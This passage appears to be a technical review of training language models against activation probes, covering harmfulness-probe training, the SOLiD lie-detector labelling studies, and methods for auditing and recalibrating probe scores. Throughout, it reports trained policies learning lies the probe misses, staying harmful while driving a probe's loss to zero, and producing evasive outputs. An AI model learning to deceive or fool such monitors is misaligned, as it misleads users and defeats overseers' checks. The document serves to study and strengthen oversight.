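| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |

The fresh probes separated the two classes about as well as before, which the researchers take as evidence that training against a probe needn't make a model harder to monitor. But fresh probes had an equally high AUROC after training against a frozen probe, even though that training left the models harmful, so their AUROC can't show whether safety training worked. The test also used existing labelled responses rather than new ones from the trained policy, so it doesn't show that a probe could classify what the policy now writes.

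Training against harmfulness probes had side effects. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests from the best continuously updated versions of the models. When someone asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, saying a "bomb" is a very tasty dish. Other responses looked like harmful code but called functions that don't exist. A large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as one repeated sentence or a bare list of numbers.

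The loss doesn't specify a good answer to a harmful request, and the KL penalty applies only to ordinary conversations. Confidence weighting is less likely to produce disrupted text, because the policy can imitate the preferred response in each pair. Responses from the honesty training stayed coherent and on topic.

### Why the results differ

Frozen probes held up in some of these studies and failed in others. The studies differ in what the training optimized and in which model supplied the activations:

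| Study | What training optimized | Activations the probe read | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | A reward for coding | Trained model's | Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 | Accuracy fell to 0.792 |
| Cao and colleagues | Answers to harmless requests | Trained model's | Kept 38% of its separation (end of template, weaker refusals) | Kept 67% |
| *Features as Rewards* | The probe's score, as a reward | Frozen copy's during training, both afterwards | Best-of-32 results barely changed | Not reported |
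| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | The probe's score, as a loss | Policy's own | Loss reached zero, but harmful compliance persisted | Fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.90 |

The last two studies both optimized a probe's score, with opposite results for frozen probes. In *Features as Rewards*, training never used the policy's own activations, so it put no direct pressure on them to improve the probe's score. The other study applied that pressure to every token. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the source of the activations caused the opposite results.

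How far the policy moved from the original probably matters too. In *Features as Rewards*, the trained policy made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6) and scored about the same on standard tests. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that further optimization might weaken the probes.

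Reinforcement learning doesn't always change activations much. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos compared models' activations for the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. For models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. But the probe in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study lost 15 percentage points of accuracy during reinforcement learning, so the training method alone doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will work afterward.

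If the developer treats a confidence weight as a constant, no gradient passes through the probe's score, so the closest precedents are studies in which training did not use the probe. In those studies, frozen probes mostly ranked examples as before, but their scores drifted. The drift matters only if the developer recalculates the weights on the policy's own activations.

### What refitting can't fix

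Refitting can make the weights less steady, because the scale of the logits can change from one refit to the next even if the ranking, the text and the labels stay the same. The penalty study doesn't show how large these changes are, because its probes use a loss that doesn't produce probabilities. Duan recorded expected calibration error, but reports only changes in ranking and recall after the updates.

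Refitting on old examples also keeps the probe tied to the old proportion of harmful text. The 1,500 responses labelled for harmfulness were half harmful and half harmless, and they stayed the same throughout training. If the policy comes to write harmful responses only rarely, refitting on such a set, however often, will still produce scores that are too high, as in the earlier base-rate example.

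## What happens when a probe helps decide preference labels?

When a probe helps decide preference labels, the trained policy can become more honest, or it can learn to tell the kinds of lies the probe misses. The outcome depends mainly on how many lies the probe catches, whether the policy trains on its own responses, and how strong the KL penalty is. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of the same procedure, which compares the probe's score with a threshold rather than using it as a weight.

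### A lie detector in the labelling step

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* calls the procedure SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It is meant for a developer who has many cheap labellers, who often prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth, and a few expensive ones who don't. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expensive labellers mark a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
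2. The developer fits a probe to the model's activations on those responses.
3. The probe scores every response in a larger preference dataset. Responses above a threshold go to the expensive labellers and the rest go to the cheap ones.
4. The policy trains on the resulting preferences.

Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples they generated with commercial language models. Each example contains background information for an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened and usage is up 12%.

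The probe was a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fit on 5% of the examples. It had an AUROC of 0.993. Its true-positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of truthful answers it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer raises both rates.

The researchers simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a lie that it flags. The Bradley-Terry model converts these rewards into label probabilities. A missed lie is preferred to a truthful answer with probability sigmoid(2 − 1), or 73%, and a flagged lie with probability sigmoid(−1 − 1), or 12%. The paper gives 5% for the flagged lie, but that would require a reward gap of 3 instead of 2. The follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski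 and colleagues, 2026), uses the same rewards and gives the correct 12%.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO, a form of on-policy reinforcement learning. For DPO, they used the labelled pairs and the conservative loss with an assumed flip rate of 5%. For GRPO, they fit a reward model to the same pairs. The policy then generated eight responses to each prompt, and training reinforced those that the reward model scored above the average for the eight.

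### How often the trained policies lied

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly as the probe got worse. The trained policies were mostly honest when the probe caught nearly all lies during labelling, but lied in more than 85% of their responses when it caught less than about 70%. With DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates.

The table shows three of the policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column follows from the label probabilities above.

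| Training | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Labels that favoured the lie | Lies in the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before training, the model lied in 22% of its responses, so labels from a good probe made it more honest. But in the first row, the model still learned to lie almost every time, even though 62% of the labels favoured the truthful response.

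The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was mediocre. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO policies with a weak penalty (β below 0.05) lied undetected about 90% of the time, and a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero. With a probe that caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. DPO policies lied less than 10% of the time at every penalty strength, but the researchers tested this only with a probe that caught about 90% of lies.

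### Why missed lies do so much damage

Unlike random flips, the wrong labels in SOLiD are concentrated on the lies the probe misses, where 73% of labels favour the lie. These lies share features, since the probe misses them partly because of their wording. A policy can learn to prefer lies with these features, and more data of the same kind makes that easier.

Lying at random earns less reward on average than telling the truth. If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. At a true-positive rate of 70%, that is −0.1, compared with 1 for the truth. A lie has a higher expected reward than the truth only if the probe is more than two-thirds likely to miss it.

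The reward model supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, so the policy gains from lying only if that model can distinguish lies the probe missed from lies it caught. When the probe catches 70% of lies, the odds that it misses a given lie are 3 to 7, and the lie's wording has to raise these odds nearly fivefold to reach 2 to 1. The required factor is 18 at a true-positive rate of 90% and 198 at 99%. A better probe also leaves fewer missed lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 pairs used for preference training, about 17,500 contain a missed lie at a true-positive rate of 70%, and fewer than 600 do at 99%.

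Cundy and Gleave found evidence for this account by training a second reward model directly on the reward values, which carry more information than preferences. It recognized about 55% of the lies the probe missed when the probe caught 70%, about 35% when it caught 88%, and almost none when it caught nearly all. Policies trained with this reward model stayed deceptive up to higher true-positive rates than those trained with the ordinary one. But the researchers doubt that recognition alone explains the results, because the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90% as the probe's true-positive rate fell from 88% to 70%.

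On-policy training makes the problem worse because the policy can generate new lies. DPO uses one truthful and one deceptive answer to each prompt, both written by other models, which makes it hard to separate what fools the probe from the answers' other differences. A GRPO policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and if one is a lie that the reward model scores highly, training makes similar lies more likely. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), every response began with nearly the same words, "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

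The formula behind DPO contains a factor of exp(reward/β), so the result can depend heavily on the penalty β. Suppose the reference model writes one lie that the probe misses for every 1,000 truthful answers, and the reward model has learned the rewards exactly. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of such a lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy writes about 22 such lies for every truthful answer. At β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and these lies stay below 1%.

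### Larger models and fewer expensive labels

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with on-policy reinforcement learning on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.15, so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. A response counted as undetected deception if it was deceptive and scored below 0.999, regardless of the threshold used for labelling. The downward trend was robust for Llama when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. The largest model had only one training run, but the trend holds without that model.

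Part of the trend comes from how often the models deceived before any training. The smallest gave deceptive answers around 80% of the time, often because they made up details, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. When the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at favouring the undetected ones. The researchers conclude that more honest reference models made up for this.

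The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later study used a stricter judge prompt that also counts misleading omissions as deceptive. Of the same 200 responses from a policy trained with a 70% probe, 57.5% were judged deceptive with the original prompt and 74% with the new one. A human annotator agreed with the new prompt's label in 28 of the 33 disagreements, so the first study probably understated how often its policies misled users.

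The researchers measured detection with the original probe on the original model's activations. To check whether this hid any deception, they fit new probes on the trained policies' activations for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The rates of undetected deception matched within the variation between runs, at every true-positive rate. This supports the measurements, but the labels were fixed before the policy trained, so refitting the probes afterward couldn't have changed what it learned. The check also compares scores with a single threshold, so it provides little evidence about their calibration.

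A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without asking an expensive labeller. If a probe flags 80% of 60,000 lies and 1% of 60,000 truthful answers, this saves 48,600 expensive labels. In the scaling study, SOLiD-Defer and the standard procedure both ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

SOLiD-Defer treats honest answers unfairly when the probe flags them by mistake. Cundy and Gleave suspected that these mistakes could also help a reward model learn how the probe works, after one of their policies lied much more than expected at a true-positive rate of 95%. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this effect, even with a probe that flagged about half of honest answers.

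One possible reason is that false alarms mostly add random noise. If the probe flags both answers in a pair, both get −1 and the label is chosen at random. With a true-positive rate of 99%, a false-positive rate of 50% and independent flags, about 69% of labels still favour the truth, compared with 87% under standard SOLiD. The random labels weaken the preference for honesty but don't reverse it for any particular kind of lie.

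### Probes fit on other text

In the experiments so far, the probe was trained on the same kind of text that it later scored. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on two other datasets. MASK contains true and false statements about situations that put a model under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple factual statements. These probes led to about as little undetected deception as the DolusChat probe, but they flagged many more honest answers.

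The table's third column gives the false-positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary of the study, when each probe catches 90% of DolusChat lies. The last column is calculated assuming equal numbers of lies and honest answers.

| Model family | Probe fit on | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 99.7% |
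| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 96% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 87% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 98% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 57–68% |

A threshold carried over from familiar data can therefore flag a large share of honest answers. Raising it doesn't solve the problem, because the probes in the table all catch the same share of lies and would miss more of them at a higher threshold.

Confidence weights based on these scores would also be wrong, unless the scores were low enough to match the share of flagged answers that are lies. For Qwen, that share is between 0.57 and 0.68, so a calibrated MASK probe's scores on flagged answers would average in that range, or lower if lies were rare. If only 5% of answers were lies, nine in ten flagged answers would be honest, even using the better of the two Qwen figures. Neither SOLiD paper tests weights or reports calibration, so the size of the error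 is unknown.

A probe can also fail when the topic stays the same but a different model writes the answers. The DolusChat answers are terse and come from commercial models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts, then scored them with the probe fit on the original answers. When set to catch a large share of lies, the probe flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. A probe fit on the model's own answers did much better on them. At 70 billion parameters, the refitted probe's false-positive rate was close to that of the original set-up until it had to catch more than 90% of lies.

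Matching the author may not be enough if the kinds of lie differ. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to judge.

The way researchers elicit lies can also make a probe look better than it is. Most of the Llama models' deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction, such as "Please be deceptive in your response". Hollinsworth and colleagues compared truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt. The probe scored the deceptive answer higher 90–100% of the time when the model had been told to lie, but when the model lied without being told to, it did so 53–72% of the time, depending on the model and the probe's training data. At the threshold in use, the probe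 flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

This test included only 271 spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 122 from the larger one, and another language model had labelled them as lies. The researchers describe them as subtle, with misleading omissions and euphemisms. Some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does, and may hardly be lies. But safety training has to deal with what models write without being told to misbehave, whereas the probe's overall AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 mostly reflects lies written on request.

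### A probe that picks both responses

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used only a probe's scores to assign preference labels. Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A linear probe scored the replies for toxicity, and for each comment the lowest-scoring reply became the preferred response for DPO and the highest-scoring one the rejected response. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also built preference pairs using a text classifier and, separately, the average score of ten probes.

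Before DPO, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. After DPO, the researchers measured how well two kinds of probe could detect toxicity in the model. The held-out probes were trained before DPO but not used to choose labels, and the refitted probes were trained on the model's activations after DPO.

| Source of labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
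| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three sets of labels reduced toxicity, and the differences between them are small. The text classifier beat a single probe by three replies on 100 test prompts, and each rate comes from one training run. The classifier also had an unfair advantage because it judged the final replies. It had supplied the labels for the probes as well, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would correct the classifier's mistakes.

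Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based DPO preserves the features the probe reads because the model needs them to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. That would be encouraging for confidence weights, but DPO trains only on the final labels, whether they come from a probe or a classifier. More training runs would be needed to rule out chance.

This method uses only the order of the scores, so calibration has no effect. It also treats a pair with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.03 exactly like one with scores of 0.02 and 0.98. If each reply had an independent 23% chance of being toxic, 27% of prompts would have no toxic reply among the five. The true share is probably higher because some prompts provoke more toxicity than others. DPO would still learn to prefer one harmless reply to another on those prompts. A confidence weight could reduce the influence of such pairs, but the researchers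 didn't try this.

### Using the same scores as weights

A weight can preserve information that a threshold discards. In one DolusChat example, a museum visitor asks whether a company's fabricated environmental achievements have been independently verified. The probe scored the dataset's lie at 0.99999 and its truthful answer close to zero. A GRPO policy answered that the exhibit rests on verified data, and the probe scored that answer at 0.119.

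Cundy and Gleave needed a threshold of about 0.999 to flag 80% of lies. At that threshold, this answer would pass as honest, and the cheap labeller would prefer it to the truth 73% of the time. Under the gap rule from the wireless example, a label that favours this lie over the truthful answer would get a weight of zero, and the correct label would get 0.12. The pair would move the policy toward the truthful answer, but only about an eighth as strongly as a pair with an obvious lie.

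Weighting a fixed dataset is also more like the DPO experiments than the GRPO ones, because the policy can't search for new responses that the probe misjudges. The DPO policies stayed mostly honest even when the probe missed a sizable share of lies.

The gap rule would still handle subtle lies poorly. In one pair written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a diplomat asks whether a recent convoy had any security breaches. The truthful answer scored 0.21 and the deceptive one 0.10, so the rule would discard a correct label on this pair and give a wrong one a weight of 0.11. Since an obvious lie gets a weight near 1, the policy would learn little from either label and would train mostly on lies that cheap labellers are more likely to notice on their own.

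## How can the weights be checked and recalibrated during training?

A developer can check the weights by labelling a random sample of the policy's newest responses and comparing the labels with the probe's scores. If they disagree, refitting the map from scores to probabilities is the first repair to try, because it needs far fewer labels than training a new probe. Studies have tested these steps separately, and often on confidence scores that don't come from probes.

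When the policy keeps writing new responses, each round of training could go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the current policy's responses, before any filtering by score.
2. Get labels from a trusted source, such as trained reviewers.
3. Plot the share of harmful responses in each score band, separately for each type of harm.
4. Refit the map on part of the sample and test it on the rest.
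5. If large errors remain, refit the probe on the new responses, then fit a new map for it.
6. Recompute the weights and keep them fixed until the next round.

If a fixed dataset is scored only once, a single audit before training is enough. For preference pairs, reviewers should check whether the recorded order is right, since the weight depends on the probability that it is.

### How many labels an audit needs

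If a share p of the responses in a score band are harmful, the share in a random sample of n responses from that band has a standard error of

√(p·(1 − p) / n)

If the true share is p = 0.9 and n = 400 examples are labeled, the standard error of the observed share is 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so the observed share will usually be within 3 points of the true one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

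Smaller samples can still reveal serious problems. With 100 labels, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and a test at the 5% level would detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 about 85% of the time. In the earlier example of disguised instructions, where only 42% of responses were safe despite a mean score of 0.93, 20 labels would almost certainly have been enough to detect the gap.

The labels also have to fall in the score band being checked. If 5% of responses score around 0.9, a simple random sample needs about 8,000 labels to put 400 in that band. Sampling 400 responses from each of five bands takes only 2,000 labels, or about 67 hours at two minutes each. Repeating this for four types of harm would take four times as long. It would also mean 20 comparisons per round, and at the 5% level about one of them will look wrong by chance even if the scores are well calibrated.

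Rare harms need stratified sampling, which means sampling some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose the policy writes 20,000 responses in a round and 400 of them are about weapons. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about ten of those. Sampling 250 weapons responses and 250 others solves this, but to correct for the uneven sampling, the analysis must count each labelled weapons response as 400/250 = 1.6 responses and each of the others as 19,600/250 = 78.4.

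Leaving out these sampling weights can hide a large error. Suppose the band around 0.5 contains 40 labelled weapons responses, 32 of them harmful, and 40 other labelled responses, 12 of them harmful. The unweighted harmful share is 44 out of 80, or 55%, which looks nearly calibrated. The weighted share is 31%, so the scores are much too high for most of what the policy writes. They are also too low for weapons responses, 80% of which are harmful. Oversampling weapons responses makes estimates for all responses together less precise, because the 500 labels then have an effective sample size of about 260.

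### Warnings that need no labels

Between audits, a developer can rerun a stored set of harmless examples through the changed model to see whether their scores have moved. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on probes for harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold.

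The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after a switch from a base Mistral model to its instruction-tuned version, the worst result in 18 comparisons. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Preference training changed the false-positive rate much less, by factors of 1.05 and 0.78 in two DPO steps.

One check estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored examples' scores. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

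Because the stored texts stay the same, this check can detect changes in activations but not changes in what the policy writes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a simple case to prove that no method can guarantee calibration without new labels. Suppose all the new responses look alike, and either 25% or 75% of them are positive. The unlabelled data are identical in both situations, so any probability a method assigns will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

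### Refitting the map first

A calibration map fitted before a shift may correct only part of the new error. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) changed its test text to capital letters, which raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the error to 0.169, and a new map fitted on the altered text reduced it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding errors were 0.202 with no map, 0.160 with the old map and 0.091 with a new one.

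Old temperatures did even worse on images, as in the earlier distortion tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the error on cloudy satellite images was almost unchanged (0.403 instead of 0.400). In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), the error rose by 0.034 under the most severe distortion.

Afrin and Shihab compared old and new maps for language models that judge answers and state a probability that each is correct. For eight judges, they moved between eight tasks, such as mathematics and summarization, and tried several corrections:

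| Correction | Labels used to fit it | ECE on the new task | Made the Brier score worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling | Old task | 0.371 | 34% of transfers |
| Temperature scaling | Old task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Base-rate estimate from unlabelled scores | Old task | 0.439 | 49% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |

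Recalibrating with sixteen new labels worked better than using any correction fitted on a single old task. Temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling, perhaps because it has only one parameter to estimate.

These judges were so badly calibrated that almost any sensible correction would help, and even the best correction left an error of 0.25. But refitting on sixteen labels could easily worsen a probe whose scores are off by only five points, because an overall proportion estimated from sixteen labels has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. A few hundred labels would be safer.

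Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test for whether an old map has failed. With 1,024 labels, the test detected only 13% of failures, partly because it is deliberately conservative and compares only averages. Labels are therefore better used to fit a new map than to test the old one.

A developer can test a recalibration map without setting aside half the labels by splitting the sample in two, fitting a map on each half and applying it to the other. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) did this with Platt scaling on models' stated probabilities. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for four untrained models and by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for three trained ones, whose error was lower to begin with.

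Conformal prediction uses a labelled sample to provide formal guarantees. For example, it can produce sets of possible labels that include the right one at least 90% of the time. Such a set doesn't provide a weight, though, and the standard guarantee holds only if the new data resemble the calibration data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* notes that its own distribution-free guarantee doesn't hold when the two differ. Under a change of language, its method still had a lower calibration error than the model's token probabilities (0.08 compared with 0.14). A new audit can restore this kind of guarantee, but only until the policy changes again.

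### When the probe needs new data

A single recalibration function can't correct scores that are too high for one group and too low for another. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on English mathematics problems to predict whether a language model would solve them. On nine other languages, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.125. Platt scaling fitted on all ten languages together reduced this only to 0.099, because the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. A new probe, trained on the same number of problems spread across the ten languages, had an ECE of 0.043.

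Differences between types of harm could cause the same problem in safety training. If the audit shows scores that are too high for medical advice and too low for threats, the developer needs a separate calibration map for each type or a new probe.

Training a probe on even a few examples from the setting where it will be used can improve how well it ranks conversations. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic conversations and trained it further on examples from the datasets where they would use it. Adding 32 examples raised the average AUROC, which kept rising up to 256 examples, the most they tried. With 256, the probe ranked conversations better than the best prompted language model. Starting from the synthetic data still helped at that size, so the old examples are worth keeping.

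However, half of the added examples were high-stakes and the study measured only AUROC, so the developer still has to fit a new calibration map if harm is rarer in practice. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), whose probes also used rebalanced classes, adds that this calibration needs its own validation.

Some failures come from how a probe combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks and on similar requests placed in very long prompts full of code:

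| Probe | Length of training prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | Short | 14% | 99% |
| Attention | Short | 10% | 88% |
| Attention | Short and long | 9% | 1.3% |
| Attention within a sliding window of ten tokens | Short | 9% | 3% |

Averaging probe scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from the harmful part. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A sliding window, which takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, worked nearly as well without long training prompts. A similar failure could occur during fine-tuning if the policy starts to produce long responses in which only a small part is harmful.

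A repair that restores how a probe ranks examples doesn't necessarily restore the scale of its scores. Duan concluded that none of the probes he repaired by mapping activations needed score calibration, but he judged the repairs only by AUROC, which measures ranking. Shire and Kim tested two versions of this mapping and found that the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 of 27 with the other. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate within 4% of its target, but this corrects the scale only at the threshold.

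### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can send responses with uncertain probe scores to a more capable model instead of giving them a small weight. Kramár and colleagues accepted their probe's decision when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining cases, roughly 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

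A judge's verdict also needs a probability before it can be used to set a weight. If an audit shows that the judge is right in 90% of the cases it receives, the 2p − 1 rule gives its labels a weight of 0.8. The audit is needed because judges make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, missed 9% of short attacks and 21% of attacks disguised as stories, and it flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

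McKenzie and colleagues send the cases with scores nearest the median to a larger model. They tested this on datasets that were half high-stakes. If only 5% of a policy's responses are harmful, the median response is probably obviously harmless, and the doubtful cases score much higher.

Trusting extreme scores is risky if the shift has made them overconfident. Suppose a developer sends the judge every response that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and training then doubles the probe's logits. A response with a 25% chance of being harmful used to score 0.25 and go to the judge. Its logit moves from −1.1 to −2.2 and its score drops to 0.10, so it now passes as safe. The judge also receives fewer cases, which makes the system look more certain even though it has become less reliable.

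Some confident errors occur without such a shift. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's score could fall when a harmful request was part of an otherwise innocent one, such as a request for a three-day plan for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street.

The judge never receives responses with extreme probe scores, so its verdicts can't reveal mistakes among them. The audit therefore has to include randomly chosen responses from both ends of the scale. If none of 300 such responses from the lowest band is harmful, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all responses in that band are harmful.

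### Matching the repair to the change

The repairs correct different problems, so the audit should guide the choice:

| Repair | What it addresses | New labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate adjustment | A change in how common harm is | A small random sample | Wrong if the text has changed too |
| Temperature refit | Scores too extreme or too cautious overall | Dozens to hundreds | Can't move a score of 0.5 |
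| Platt refit | The same, plus scores too high or too low overall | Hundreds | Can't fix errors that differ by type |
| New probe on the policy's responses | New kinds of text, or a worse ranking | Hundreds or more | Needs a new map afterwards |
| Scoring on a frozen copy of the model | Changed activations | None | Doesn't help with new kinds of text |
| Capped weights | Damage from overconfident scores | None | Doesn't correct the scores |
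| Stronger judge | Doubtful cases | Enough to measure the judge's accuracy | Misses confident errors |

Base-rate adjustment has the strictest conditions. It assumes that harmful and harmless responses each look as they did before, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also requires scores that are already calibrated on the old data. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores worked when only the base rate had changed, but made things worse in about half of the shifts from one real task to another. Auditing a random sample measures the base rate directly.

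Capping the weights is useful while the developer waits for labels. In the earlier example with weights of 0.1 and 1, a cap of 0.5 lowers the ratio of net push to noise only slightly, from 10.4 to 10.1, if the confidence scores are right. If the confident group's labels are right only 60% of the time, the cap raises the ratio from 2.8 to 3.3, which recovers about two thirds of the loss relative to equal weights.
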